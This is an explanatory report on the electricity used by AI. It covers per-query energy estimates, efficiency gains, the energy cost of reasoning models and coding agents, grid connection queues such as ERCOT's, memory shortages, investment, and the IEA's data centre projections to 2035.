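Google also calculates its median in an unusual way. It averages the energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranks the models from lowest to highest, and publishes the average for the model that handles the middle prompt. Suppose a small model handles 60% of prompts at 0.2 Wh each, a medium one 30% at 1 Wh, and a large one 10% at 10 Wh. The median would be 0.2 Wh, but the mean would be about 1.4 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very energy-intensive prompts would distort the mean, which is reasonable for describing a typical user. Estimating total energy use requires the mean, which Google has not published.

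OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh. He did not explain what counted as a query or which equipment the figure covered.

Microsoft's researchers calculated their figure instead of metering a service. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, combined the power draw of a server with its speed in tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads and writes. As an illustration, a server that draws 8 kW including cooling, and writes 2,000 tokens a second for all its users together, needs 0.15 seconds for a 300-token answer:

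8,000 W × 0.15 s ÷ 3,600 = 0.33 Wh

The study's median for large models is 0.31 Wh per query, and half of the simulated queries fall between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The IEA quotes 0.34 Wh, but the revised paper gives the lower number. The calculation uses openly available models and assumes busy servers. Spare capacity, networking and uneven demand would add 31%, which the researchers include only when they estimate a whole fleet's use.

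Later work has mostly confirmed these values for simple questions. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates for different AI tasks and adjusted them to cover the same equipment. Five independent estimates for ordinary chatbot answers fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Most of these describe 2025 systems, so they are of little use for judging how far the energy used per simple answer has fallen since.

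### How the energy per query falls

A language model first reads the prompt and then writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips fetch the model's parameters, its internal numbers, from memory. Batching groups requests from many users so that a single fetch can serve all of them. If the server in the example handled one user at a time, it might write 100 tokens a second while drawing 5 kW. The same answer would take three seconds and use 4.2 Wh, more than 12 times as much energy as with batching.

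Other software methods reduce the work for each token:

- Caching stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so the chips do not have to repeat the calculation.
- Speculative decoding has a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks together. Oviedo and colleagues cite speed gains of two to three times.
- Lower numerical precision means storing numbers in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 raises output per second by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.4.
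- Distillation uses a large model to train a smaller one, and can cut energy use by a factor of five to ten.
- Sparser models, known as mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token.

Oviedo and colleagues expect energy efficiency to improve by 1.5 to 10 times from changes to models, 1.5 to 5 times from how companies run them, and 1.5 to 2.5 times from hardware and buildings. Multiplying the upper ends would give 125 times, but the gains overlap, and they consider 8 to 20 times realistic for the next generation of systems.

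Hardware efficiency improves more slowly than software efficiency. According to Spencer and Singh, the performance per watt of leading AI chips has risen by roughly 30 to 40% a year over the past decade, and the gains are gradually slowing. Owners also benefit only when they install new chips, while a software update can quickly reach chips already in use.

More efficient buildings offer a smaller gain, which an operator can make only once. Cutting PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 saves a quarter of a site's electricity, but the design of the cooling system largely fixes PUE when the site is built. The companies that run the most AI have little left to save. At Google's average PUE of 1.09, eliminating all overhead would cut total use by only 8%.

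### Does energy per task fall tenfold each year?

The IEA says in its executive summary that energy use per AI task has fallen by "at least an order of magnitude annually in recent years". The two main pieces of evidence in the supporting chapter give very different rates of decline.

One is a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the computing needed to reach a given level of language model performance halves about every eight months. Over a year, that is a factor of 2.8. Including the gain from chips gives:

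2^(12/8) × 1.3 to 1.4 = 3.7 to 4.0

The other is Google's report that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to better use of the machines, which multiply to about 32-fold.

The two rates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied the computing used in training, so their rate excludes savings from batching, lower precision and other ways of running a finished model more efficiently. Google's rate includes those savings, but it can also change sharply when the company moves prompts from one model to another. Suppose that, a year earlier, the small model in the example above had handled 40% of prompts and the medium one 50%, which would have made the median 1 Wh. Moving a fifth of all prompts to the small model would cut the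 median by a factor of five but the mean by only 10%. Google does not report how much of the 33-fold fall came from such shifts, though it lists smaller, distilled models among the causes.

Google also seems to have started out inefficient. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. A widely cited 2023 estimate put a ChatGPT query at only about 3 Wh, and Oviedo and colleagues consider even 3 Wh much too high for a well-run service.

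The 2023 estimate also makes it hard to believe that energy use fell tenfold each year for several years. At that rate, a query that used 0.24 Wh in 2025 would have used 24 Wh in 2023, eight times the estimate from that year. The comparison is imperfect because the 2025 models were much better. Energy use probably fell faster for a task of fixed difficulty than for a typical query.

An estimate that energy per task falls fourfold a year is therefore probably too low, since it leaves out most of the savings from running models more efficiently. A tenfold fall is plausible for some services in some years, but Google is the only company to have published a measured trend, and it covers a single year. Spencer and Singh also point to the steep fall in token prices, but this is weaker evidence because prices depend on competition and profit margins as well as on energy.

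### Reasoning, video and agents

The falling figures apply to a given kind of task, while people are moving to heavier kinds. Spencer and Singh compare five cases in a chart, counting only the electricity of the GPUs:

| Case | GPU electricity, Wh | How the IEA obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Text answer, medium model | 0.05 | Benchmark |
| Text answer, large model | 0.31 | Benchmark |
| Agentic task without reasoning | 1.14 | Scaled from the medium model |
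| Text answer with reasoning, medium model | 7.6 | Benchmark |
| Agentic task with reasoning | 50 | Scaled from the medium model |

A reasoning model writes out long intermediate working before it answers. The first and fourth rows describe the same model with reasoning off and on, and turning it on multiplies the energy use by about 150. That increase is extreme. The benchmark tests covered 40 models, and Fortune (2025) reported that reasoning multiplied energy use by 30 on average. The 50 Wh figure for an agentic task also comes from the model in those two rows, so it may be too high for the four to six successive model calls that the IEA assumes.

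The benchmark values come from the AI Energy Score, a project led by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face and the software company Salesforce. Hugging Face runs every model on the same type of Nvidia chip so that the results are comparable. These results need correcting in both directions to estimate what a commercial service uses. Google's measurements suggest multiplying GPU energy by 1.72 to include the rest of the server, idle machines and cooling, which would turn 50 Wh into 86 Wh. But the benchmark processes one request at a time, so it misses the energy saved by batching requests. For one 70-billion-parameter model, Oviedo and colleagues compare a benchmark result of about 1 Wh with their own estimate of 0.09 Wh on a busy server.

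Bahi's collection covers more kinds of task and includes the whole server and the building's overhead:

| Task | Central estimate, Wh | Range, Wh |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Answer with reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |
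| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 |

The video estimate is a rough guide to the order of magnitude. It is the median of three values for open models, the highest of which is 220 times the lowest. No company has published measurements for the commercial video generators that most people use.

The estimates for agents are based on the logs of two people. One is the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who reported eight weeks of his own use in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026). He typed 1,138 prompts into the coding agent Claude Code, which made more than 14,000 calls to the underlying model. He estimates that this used about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt.

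An agent uses so much energy mainly because, at every step, the model processes the whole record of the job so far, including the files it has opened and the commands it has run. Hausfather's prompts used an average of 2.9 million tokens each, compared with about a thousand in a simple chat exchange. About 96% of the agent's tokens were cached text it was rereading, and only 0.4% were new output.

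Bahi's database includes energy factors for each type of token, taken from the analyst Simon Couch. Applied to Hausfather's average prompt, they give:

- new output: 0.012 million tokens × 1,950 Wh per million = 23 Wh
- new input: 0.104 million × 390 = 41 Wh
- cached text: 2.784 million × 39 = 109 Wh

The total of about 170 Wh is close to Hausfather's own estimate, but almost two-thirds of that total comes from reading cached text, and no AI company has disclosed how much energy this takes. The calculation assumes that cached text takes a tenth of the energy of fresh input, in line with what providers charge. If it took 1%, the total would be about 75 Wh, and if it took 25%, about 335 Wh.

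The token pattern looks typical of coding agents. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), a study of agents used in software development, found that cached text made up 94.8% of tokens. The size of the jobs varies much more. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, put a median session at 41 Wh, while Hausfather's median session took about 600 Wh. Hausfather used far more tokens per session, partly because he ran large data analyses with several agents at once, and he expects most people use much less.

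### Where the rest of the electricity goes

Spencer and Singh test how much of data centres' electricity use ordinary questions could explain. They assume 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all internet searches and four times the number ChatGPT handled in mid-2025. They allow 1 Wh for each, to cover some heavier requests:

10 billion × 1 Wh × 365 = 3.65 TWh a year

That is less than 1% of the electricity used by all data centres in 2025, and about 2% of the 155 TWh used by AI-focused ones. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie calls the remaining 98% a puzzle. This gap does not cast doubt on the IEA's total, because the IEA counts servers rather than queries.

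The allowance of 1 Wh could be too low, since a few heavy requests can use most of the electricity. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that the heaviest 10% of requests used about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical per-query figure by the number of prompts people typed underestimated the total by a factor of 3.4 for present use, and by a factor of 15 in a 2030 scenario with many more agents.

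Applying those factors to 10 billion prompts at 0.34 Wh gives about 4 TWh and 19 TWh a year. Even the higher figure is 12% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. University use may differ from use worldwide, but the factors would have to be far larger for prompts to account for all of that electricity.

Training explains some of the remainder. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an estimate of 0.31 TWh for training Grok 4, a large model from xAI. A hundred such runs would use 31 TWh, a fifth of the total for AI-focused sites. Estimates for finished models leave out the many experiments developers run and the models they abandon. An older Google study attributed about three-fifths of the company's machine-learning energy to inference, leaving two-fifths for training. The IEA believes the balance has since shifted "decisively"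 towards inference but gives no percentage.

Video generation could use a significant amount of electricity if people make enough clips. At 124 Wh each, about 220 million clips a day would use 10 TWh a year. There are no public figures for how many clips people generate.

Agents were probably a modest part of the total in 2025. To use 100 TWh a year, they would have to complete about 5.5 billion tasks a day at 50 Wh each, or 1.8 billion at 150 Wh. ChatGPT was handling 2.5 billion prompts of all kinds a day in mid-2025, and most were far simpler. But agents could change the total without everyone using them. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave an agent ten tasks and asked 20 short questions a day, they would use 550 TWh a year at today's energy per task, more than all data centres used in 2025.

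Ritchie considers AI built into other services the most plausible explanation. Search engines write summaries, social networks choose posts and advertisements, and companies use AI in office software, often without the user asking for it. Many of these operations use very little energy, though. Bahi gives 0.0023 Wh for a simple text classification, so using 10 TWh a year would take about 12 trillion classifications a day, or nearly 1,500 for every person on Earth. Systems that score many posts each time someone opens an app might reach that number, but far fewer AI-written summaries would use the same energy.

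Part of the gap may not correspond to any task, because the 155 TWh also includes electricity used by accelerators waiting for work and by other equipment at AI-focused sites.

Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how their electricity use divides between training, chat, video, agents and embedded services. Spencer and Singh note that none of the companies with per-query figures has published this breakdown for the capacity it plans to build. The IEA asks companies to disclose data more systematically, and Garland and Heneghan want providers to report energy by type of task. Such reports would need averages and volumes as well as medians. For example, if Gemini answered a billion text prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each, it would use 0.09 TWh a year, about 0.2% of the electricity used by Google's data centres in 2025.

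### Whether efficiency lowers total use

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because people would find new uses for cheaper power. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. It applies to AI if using less energy per task leads people to use AI so much more that total electricity use rises.

AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the energy per task fell fourfold, they did about six times as much work, and if it fell tenfold, about 15 times as much. AI companies reported that users grew threefold and revenue fivefold, which fits the lower estimate better, although neither is a direct measure of tasks.

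AI use can grow faster than prices fall. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) cites Uber, which used 5.5 times as many tokens after a year in which the price per token halved. Its token bill would have been 2.75 times as large, and the company spent its annual AI budget within months. Heavier use is also spreading among software customers. Hausfather cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, according to which 97% of use through its programming interface now follows patterns associated with agents.

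This evidence does not establish that efficiency caused the growth. People also adopted agents because models became able to finish useful work, and some would have paid the old prices. Separating the two effects would require data on how customers respond to price changes when model quality stays the same.

Oviedo and colleagues expect efficiency gains to restrain electricity demand, as they did with earlier computing. A 1999 forecast put the internet's share of US electricity at half by 2010, but data centres reached only about 2%. A 2015 projection that the world's data centres would use 8,000 TWh in 2030 was more than eight times the IEA's current projection for that year. In the researchers' model, a billion queries a day use 0.7 GWh. Making a tenth of them long reasoning queries raises that to 1.7 GWh, and expected efficiency gains lower it to 0.8 GWh. The calculation holds the number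 of queries fixed, so it cannot test the Jevons paradox. The researchers, who all work for Microsoft, acknowledge that cheaper queries could increase use.

Human attention limits the demand for ordinary chat. In slides presented in June 2026, the IEA estimated that the electricity data centres currently use could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Agents weaken that limit because they can work for hours without anyone reading along.

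Users could also save a lot of energy by choosing simpler tools. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared models that scored above 80% on a difficult US school mathematics competition. GPU energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh, depending on the model and the hardware. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) found that more complex arrangements of agents generally used more energy on software tasks but rarely performed better overall. Spencer and Singh doubt that users will choose simpler tools, because competition pushes companies to offer more powerful models than most tasks need.

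Over the next few years, AI data centres' electricity use will probably depend more on the number of accelerators in operation than on the energy per query. While demand for computing exceeds supply, an operator that halves the energy per query can answer twice as many queries with the same chips and almost the same amount of electricity.

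## What limits how fast data centres are built

The number of accelerators in operation depends on how many chips factories can make and how quickly developers can finish buildings with enough power to run them. Spencer and Singh found in April 2026 that shortages of memory chips, electrical equipment and grid connections were slowing the build-out. A project needs all of these, so the scarcest one limits how fast it can be completed. It also needs money and the consent of the authorities where it is built.

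### Memory and chip packaging

An accelerator can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies data. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. The leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of memory in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027.

Manufacturers make chips on silicon discs called wafers, and a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. A factory that moves 30% of its wafers to HBM loses 30% of its ordinary memory output and gains HBM equal to only 10% of its former output, so makers of phones and computers face shortages too.

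Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Inventories fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' a year later. Analysts estimate that production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can support at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, roughly the pace the IEA's central projection requires. The world's data centres added 17 GW of capacity of all kinds in 2025, so growth can still speed up despite the shortage, but not by much.

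A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, and in April the IEA expected the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers have since given later dates. In July, Samsung told investors that the shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would last through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). The head of SK Hynix also expected 2027 to be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*), and in October the company warned that the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

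Memory makers gain when customers fear a shortage. Samsung is moving 60 to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts, which worried buyers sign more readily. SK Hynix's accounts are stronger evidence of a shortage, and memory has clearly become scarcer since April. In a single quarter, the company made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80%, and customers have already reserved more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

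The 2030 date is much less certain. SK Hynix is raising its investment by about a third this year, to at least 40 trillion won, and factories started now would begin production around 2028. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, describes investors' worries about oversupply, and Howell (2026) also raises this risk in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*. If AI companies cut their spending as the new factories opened, the shortage could end abruptly.

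Packaging, the final stage of chip production, was the better-known problem in 2025. It encloses the silicon in a casing that distributes power and carries away heat, and in AI accelerators it also joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory. Spencer and Singh say that packaging limited output in 2025, and that memory did too from the second half of that year. The memory shortage has since worsened, making packaging less likely to be the tightest limit, because an accelerator cannot be finished without its memory.

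### Transformers and grid connections

Transformers raise or lower voltage, and a large data centre needs them both at its grid connection and inside the site. Buyers wait two to three years on average for one, because factories are short of skilled workers and of grain-oriented steel, which is used in transformer cores. Gas turbines, which some developers want for their own power plants, can take around five years to arrive.

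The IEA said in April 2026 that transformer supply had tightened over the previous year. The wait for transformers is hardest on newcomers, because a company that builds continuously can order them before it has chosen a site. Demand for grid equipment has remained strong since April. GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment, paid $9 billion for the equipment maker Trench, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). The purchase does not by itself increase the supply of transformers.

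Connecting to the grid takes longest, with waits of five to ten years in many places, far longer than it takes to build the data centre itself. Before connecting a large site, the grid operator studies whether the existing lines can carry the extra power without overloading or causing faults elsewhere. If they cannot, someone has to pay for new substations and lines, get permits for them and build them.

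Power plants face similar delays in connecting to the grid. In the United States, the median plant that began operating in 2025 had applied for its connection more than five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures cited by Nexithon Technologies. Grid operators often have to study both kinds of project, so a surge of applications from data centres can also delay the plants that would supply them.

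### Why connection queues overstate demand

A developer that wants to connect a large site applies to the local utility or grid operator, which adds the project to its connection queue. Applying costs little compared with building a data centre, and a secured connection makes land more valuable. A developer may therefore apply in several places while intending to build in one, or apply without a customer. Even serious developers often ask for more power than they need at first, because they fill their buildings with servers gradually.

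Texas has unusually good data because the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, publishes the total size of the requests it has received from large electricity users. The table combines Spencer and Singh's figures with later ones from Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025), New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* and Walton's *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (2026).

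| Date | Requests from large users, GW | Multiple of the record peak at the time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 63 | 0.7 |
| April 2025 | 130 | 1.5 |
| November 2025 | 226 | 2.7 |
| January 2026 | over 230 | 2.7 |
| Late May 2026 | 438 | 5.2 |
| August 2026 | 474 | 5.2 |

The record peak is the most electricity all ERCOT's customers have ever used at one moment. It was 85 GW until 22 July 2026, when it rose to 91.1 GW. About three-quarters of the requests in December 2024 came from data centres.

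Much of the increase in early 2026 came from a single batch of 137 newly received submissions, for about 140 GW in total. LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial series compiled from ERCOT's presentations, shows the queue growing by 172 GW in March, just after ERCOT added the batch.

Developers could not build all 474 GW, which is more than four times the installed capacity of all the world's data centres in 2025. The world's entire supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is enough for 25 GW of AI servers a year, so equipping that much capacity would take about 19 years.

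In March 2026, ERCOT had approved 9.0 GW of the queue to switch on and observed 3.9 GW in operation, about 1% of all requests. The 3.9 GW figure overstates how much electricity the sites use at any one time. According to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), it is the sum of the highest level each site has ever reached, and the sites did not reach those levels at the same time.

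It is harder to predict how much will eventually be built, because developers have only recently begun applying to connect so many data centres. The record for power plants is longer. Of the US generating capacity for which developers requested a connection between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn about three-quarters. If the Texas requests had the same success rate, about 62 GW would be built. That is still two-thirds of ERCOT's record peak demand, so planners cannot ignore the queue. But data centres are a different business, and their success rate could be much higher or lower.

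Some people in the industry also doubt the totals. James Burke, who runs the power company Vistra, said developers' speculation had inflated queues across the country and "especially in ERCOT" (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). Vistra owns power plants and benefits when investors expect high demand, so Burke had little reason to play down the queue.

Contracts are a better guide to new demand than requests. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that AEP Texas, one of the state's utilities, has contracts for 41 GW of it, but the utility warns that the timing depends on available resources.

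The Canadian province of Alberta has the same problem as Texas. Data centres there applied to connect 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 GW.

### Reforming the queues

Grid operators are trying to remove weak projects and speed up the rest. Many now ask for larger upfront payments and set deadlines for each stage. Some connect projects in the order they become ready instead of the order they applied. Others offer non-firm connections, which let a site connect sooner if it agrees to use less power when the grid is under strain.

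Texas has gone further than most by changing how it studies large projects. Under rules that became final on 18 June 2026, the grid operator ERCOT studies them together in batches, starting with one called Batch Zero. According to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026), projects that had already passed certain studies can enter as "base load" and keep the capacity set aside for them. Others enter as "studied load", and ERCOT decides how much capacity they get, while some do not qualify.

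On 3 August, before ERCOT had told developers which group they were in, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT to verify data centre projects before advancing them. The state's regulator later let ERCOT keep processing projects during the audit, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains. ERCOT issued provisional classifications on 3 September, according to Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). These classifications stand only if the projects pass the audit, and ERCOT's report is due on 10 December.

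Developers have to show that they control their land, for example through a lease or purchase agreement, and that they have ordered equipment with long delivery times. ERCOT's staff also planned to visit sites due to connect soon, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

Nexithon Technologies reports that ERCOT asked about 465 projects and received replies for 433, which account for about 177 GW. That is well under half of the 474 GW in the queue, but almost twice the record peak demand. ERCOT sent further questions to 80% of the developers. Common problems included missing proof of land control, unproven equipment orders and uncertainty about how much financial security developers had provided. Some of these developers may have real projects but poor paperwork.

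Deposits remain small beside the cost of a data centre. Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, holds about $2.0 billion in security for the 45 GW of projects it entered in Batch Zero:

$2.0 billion ÷ 45 million kW = $44 per kW

An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, about a thousand times the deposit for a place in the queue. The deposit may deter someone with no money, but a well-funded developer could easily afford to keep several places.

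The audit has made it harder to connect to the grid in Texas in the short run. If it removes enough speculative projects, the remaining ones could connect sooner, although they will still need the same lines and substations.

### What developers are building

Satellite images show construction directly, so they are a useful check on announcements. At the 21 very large US sites that Spencer and Singh examined, floor space and estimated capacity tripled in 18 months. Total capacity rose by about 4 GW to more than 6 GW, which is somewhat less than 3 GW of growth a year.

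The IEA estimates that developers had completed 6 GW of capacity at these sites, well under half of what they planned. The largest site is planned at 5 GW and each of the others at 600 MW or more, so the planned total is at least 17 GW. Electricity use at the sites was probably well below what 6 GW suggests, because the IEA estimates capacity from finished floor space and servers arrive later.

Almost all of these sites are near cities, and the wider industry is also staying close to established locations. Existing clusters will receive around 65% of the capacity under construction and nearly 55% of the capacity announced but not started. The lower share for announced projects suggests that developers are gradually looking elsewhere, partly because larger data centres are harder to fit near existing clusters.

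Among the established markets, Europe's planned projects are the most spread out, but clusters will still hold more than half of its capacity. Clusters are less common in the Middle East and Africa. A single project can also transform a small market. The gigawatt-scale data centres planned in the Middle East would have about ten times the region's current data centre capacity, and most are at an early stage.

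The clustering of data centres makes the grid shortage worse because existing ones have often taken the spare capacity in the places developers prefer. Developers can avoid the local shortage by moving further away, but a remote site may need new power lines that take years to build.

### Paying for the build-out

An AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its computing equipment, so a 1 GW data centre costs $40 billion to $50 billion. The IEA estimates that the growth it projects would require investing $3.9 trillion in data centres from 2026 to 2030, an average of $780 billion a year.

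Five large technology companies had capital spending of more than $400 billion in 2025. When the IEA published its report in April 2026, leading technology and cloud companies had announced $715 billion for the year, 75% more than in 2025. If they spent all of it on advanced AI data centres, it would pay for 14 to 18 GW:

$715 billion ÷ $50,000 to $40,000 per kW = 14 to 18 million kW

This is below the 25 GW of AI servers that memory production could support, which suggests that money may limit construction about as much as memory does. The comparison is rough because other companies also invest, and part of the $715 billion goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

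Companies' spending plans have grown since April. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) puts 2026 capital spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. These four alone could spend about $740 billion, more than the larger group had announced in the spring.

Commitments for later years are even larger. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). This total isn't comparable with the $3.9 trillion the IEA says the world needs by 2030, because it includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to data centres. But long commitments make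 it harder for the companies to slow down quickly.

Until recently, the largest companies paid for data centres mostly with cash from their operations. Spencer and Singh expected capital spending to absorb almost all of that cash in 2026. AI companies had already issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025. By October the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their operations brought in.

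The pace of construction now depends more on what investors think of AI. Their enthusiasm had already cooled by early 2026, when newer cloud companies specialising in AI had lost almost all of the stock market gains they made between March and October 2025. By late October 2026, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak despite record profits, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. Ganglani attributes those fears to doubts about returns and to delays in building data centres, so physical shortages can also make finance harder to get.

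Investors are still funding AI companies, however. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The companies now plan to spend more than they planned in April, but they have less of their own cash to fall back on if investors stop funding them.

### Local opposition

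People who live near proposed data centres worry about electricity bills and the environment. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents in the United States blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion, according to figures from Data Center Watch that Spencer and Singh cite. At the cost per gigawatt of an advanced AI site, $98 billion would pay for about 2 GW of capacity. Some of the delayed projects may go ahead later or move to another town.

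The Texas audit affects far more capacity. The research firm BNEF estimated that it could delay 49.8 GW of data centre demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Many of those projects might not have been built anyway. The cost is about $300 per kilowatt, less than 1% of the price of an AI data centre, so the delay is unlikely to make a sound project unprofitable.

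The audit partly responds to fears about the grid, but it also covers water use, public subsidies and effects on nearby communities. Officials have limited power over these subjects. State regulators told legislators in August that they had no explicit authority over community impacts and would rely on voluntary statements from developers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Opposition has become a bigger obstacle in Texas since April, and it could soon affect costs as well as schedules. At least 37 US states had tax incentives for data centres in late 2025. In August a senior member of a Texas House committee promised a bill to repeal the state's sales tax exemption for data centres and predicted that it would pass. If a 1 GW site needed $30 billion of taxable equipment, repeal would add almost $1.9 billion to its cost at the state's 6.25% rate. That is about six times the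 cost of the audit for a site of that size, based on BNEF's upper estimate.

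## The projections to 2030 and 2035

To project data centres' electricity use, the IEA has to judge how long the shortages will last, how much investors will pay for and how quickly people will adopt AI. Because these are uncertain, Spencer and Singh set out four cases, which the agency introduced in its 2025 report and updated in April 2026.

### The four cases

- The Base Case is the central projection. It weighs the growth of AI and of investment against the bottlenecks in energy and computing equipment.
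- In the Lift-Off Case, people adopt AI faster and want more digital services. Factories expand and governments shorten the wait for grid connections, so the bottlenecks ease over time.
- The High Efficiency Case has the same demand for AI as the Base Case, but companies choose smaller models where these are good enough and keep making models more efficient. Some of the work may also move from data centres to devices near the user.
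- In the Headwinds Case, adoption is slower and AI companies struggle to make money, so investment falls. Local constraints and problems with electricity supply delay construction. Higher interest rates or trade restrictions could have a similar effect.

The levels in the table come from the IEA's data tables. The growth figures are calculated from those levels and the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025.

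| Case | 2030, TWh | Average increase to 2030, TWh a year | Growth to 2030, % a year | 2035, TWh | Growth from 2030 to 2035, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,008 | 105 | 15.8 | 1,637 | 10.2 |
| Base | 945 | 92 | 14.3 | 1,193 | 4.8 |
| High Efficiency | 868 | 77 | 12.3 | 1,013 | 3.1 |
| Headwinds | 833 | 70 | 11.4 | 942 | 2.5 |

The Base Case figure for 2030, which the executive summary rounds to 950 TWh, is unchanged from the 2025 report. In the Base Case, data centres account for slightly less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity use to 2030.

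In all four cases, data centres' electricity use grows more slowly in percentage terms than it did in 2025. If it kept growing at its 2025 percentage rate, it would reach about 1,045 TWh in 2030, more than in the Lift-Off Case. None of the cases includes a slump, either. Even in the Headwinds Case, electricity use rises by an average of 70 TWh a year to 2030, about as much as in 2025.

Electricity use could be higher than the highest case or lower than the lowest. For example, weak investment and more efficient models could occur together, which would put electricity use below all four cases. The IEA does not assign probabilities to the cases.

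### What drives the Base Case

The IEA's projection, like its estimate for 2025, starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship. In the Base Case, yearly shipments of accelerators grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, or about 17% a year, in line with a forecast by the research firm Omdia. By 2030, data centres add around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year, not counting cooling or conventional servers.

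Electricity use at AI-focused centres more than triples over the same period. It can grow faster than shipments because each year's servers join the ones already running. Suppose that every accelerator lasts five years and that shipments had grown by 50% a year up to 2025. The stock in 2025 would then equal 2.6 times that year's shipments. If shipments grew by 17% a year afterwards, the stock in 2030 would equal 8.2 times the 2025 shipments:

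8.2 ÷ 2.6 = 3.2

In this example the stock triples even though growth in shipments slows sharply. If new accelerators also draw more power than old ones, electricity use rises further.

The same arithmetic explains why growth slows after 2030. Once yearly shipments stop rising, new servers eventually only replace old ones. If servers lasted five years and shipments stayed at 20 GW a year, the fleet would level off at 100 GW. In the Base Case, data centres' electricity use grows by about 50 TWh a year between 2030 and 2035, little more than half the yearly increase before 2030.

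The IEA uses industry forecasts that extend only about five years ahead. It therefore has much less evidence for the slowdown after 2030 than for the earlier one, and its 2035 figures depend more on its own assumptions.

### The implied slowdown in AI

In the Base Case, electricity use at AI-focused centres reaches 465 TWh in 2030. That is growth of about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. If use kept growing by 50% a year from roughly 155 TWh, the result would be very different:

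155 TWh × 1.5^5 = 1,177 TWh

That is more than *all* data centres use in 2030 in any of the four cases. Starting from 150 TWh, the result would still be about 1,140 TWh.

Growth does not slow when measured in terawatt-hours. Electricity use by AI-focused centres rose by about 52 TWh in 2025, and in the Base Case it rises by an average of 62 TWh a year to 2030. The percentage growth rate falls because the total keeps getting larger while the yearly increase changes little. We would expect this pattern if factories and grid companies could supply only slightly more each year.

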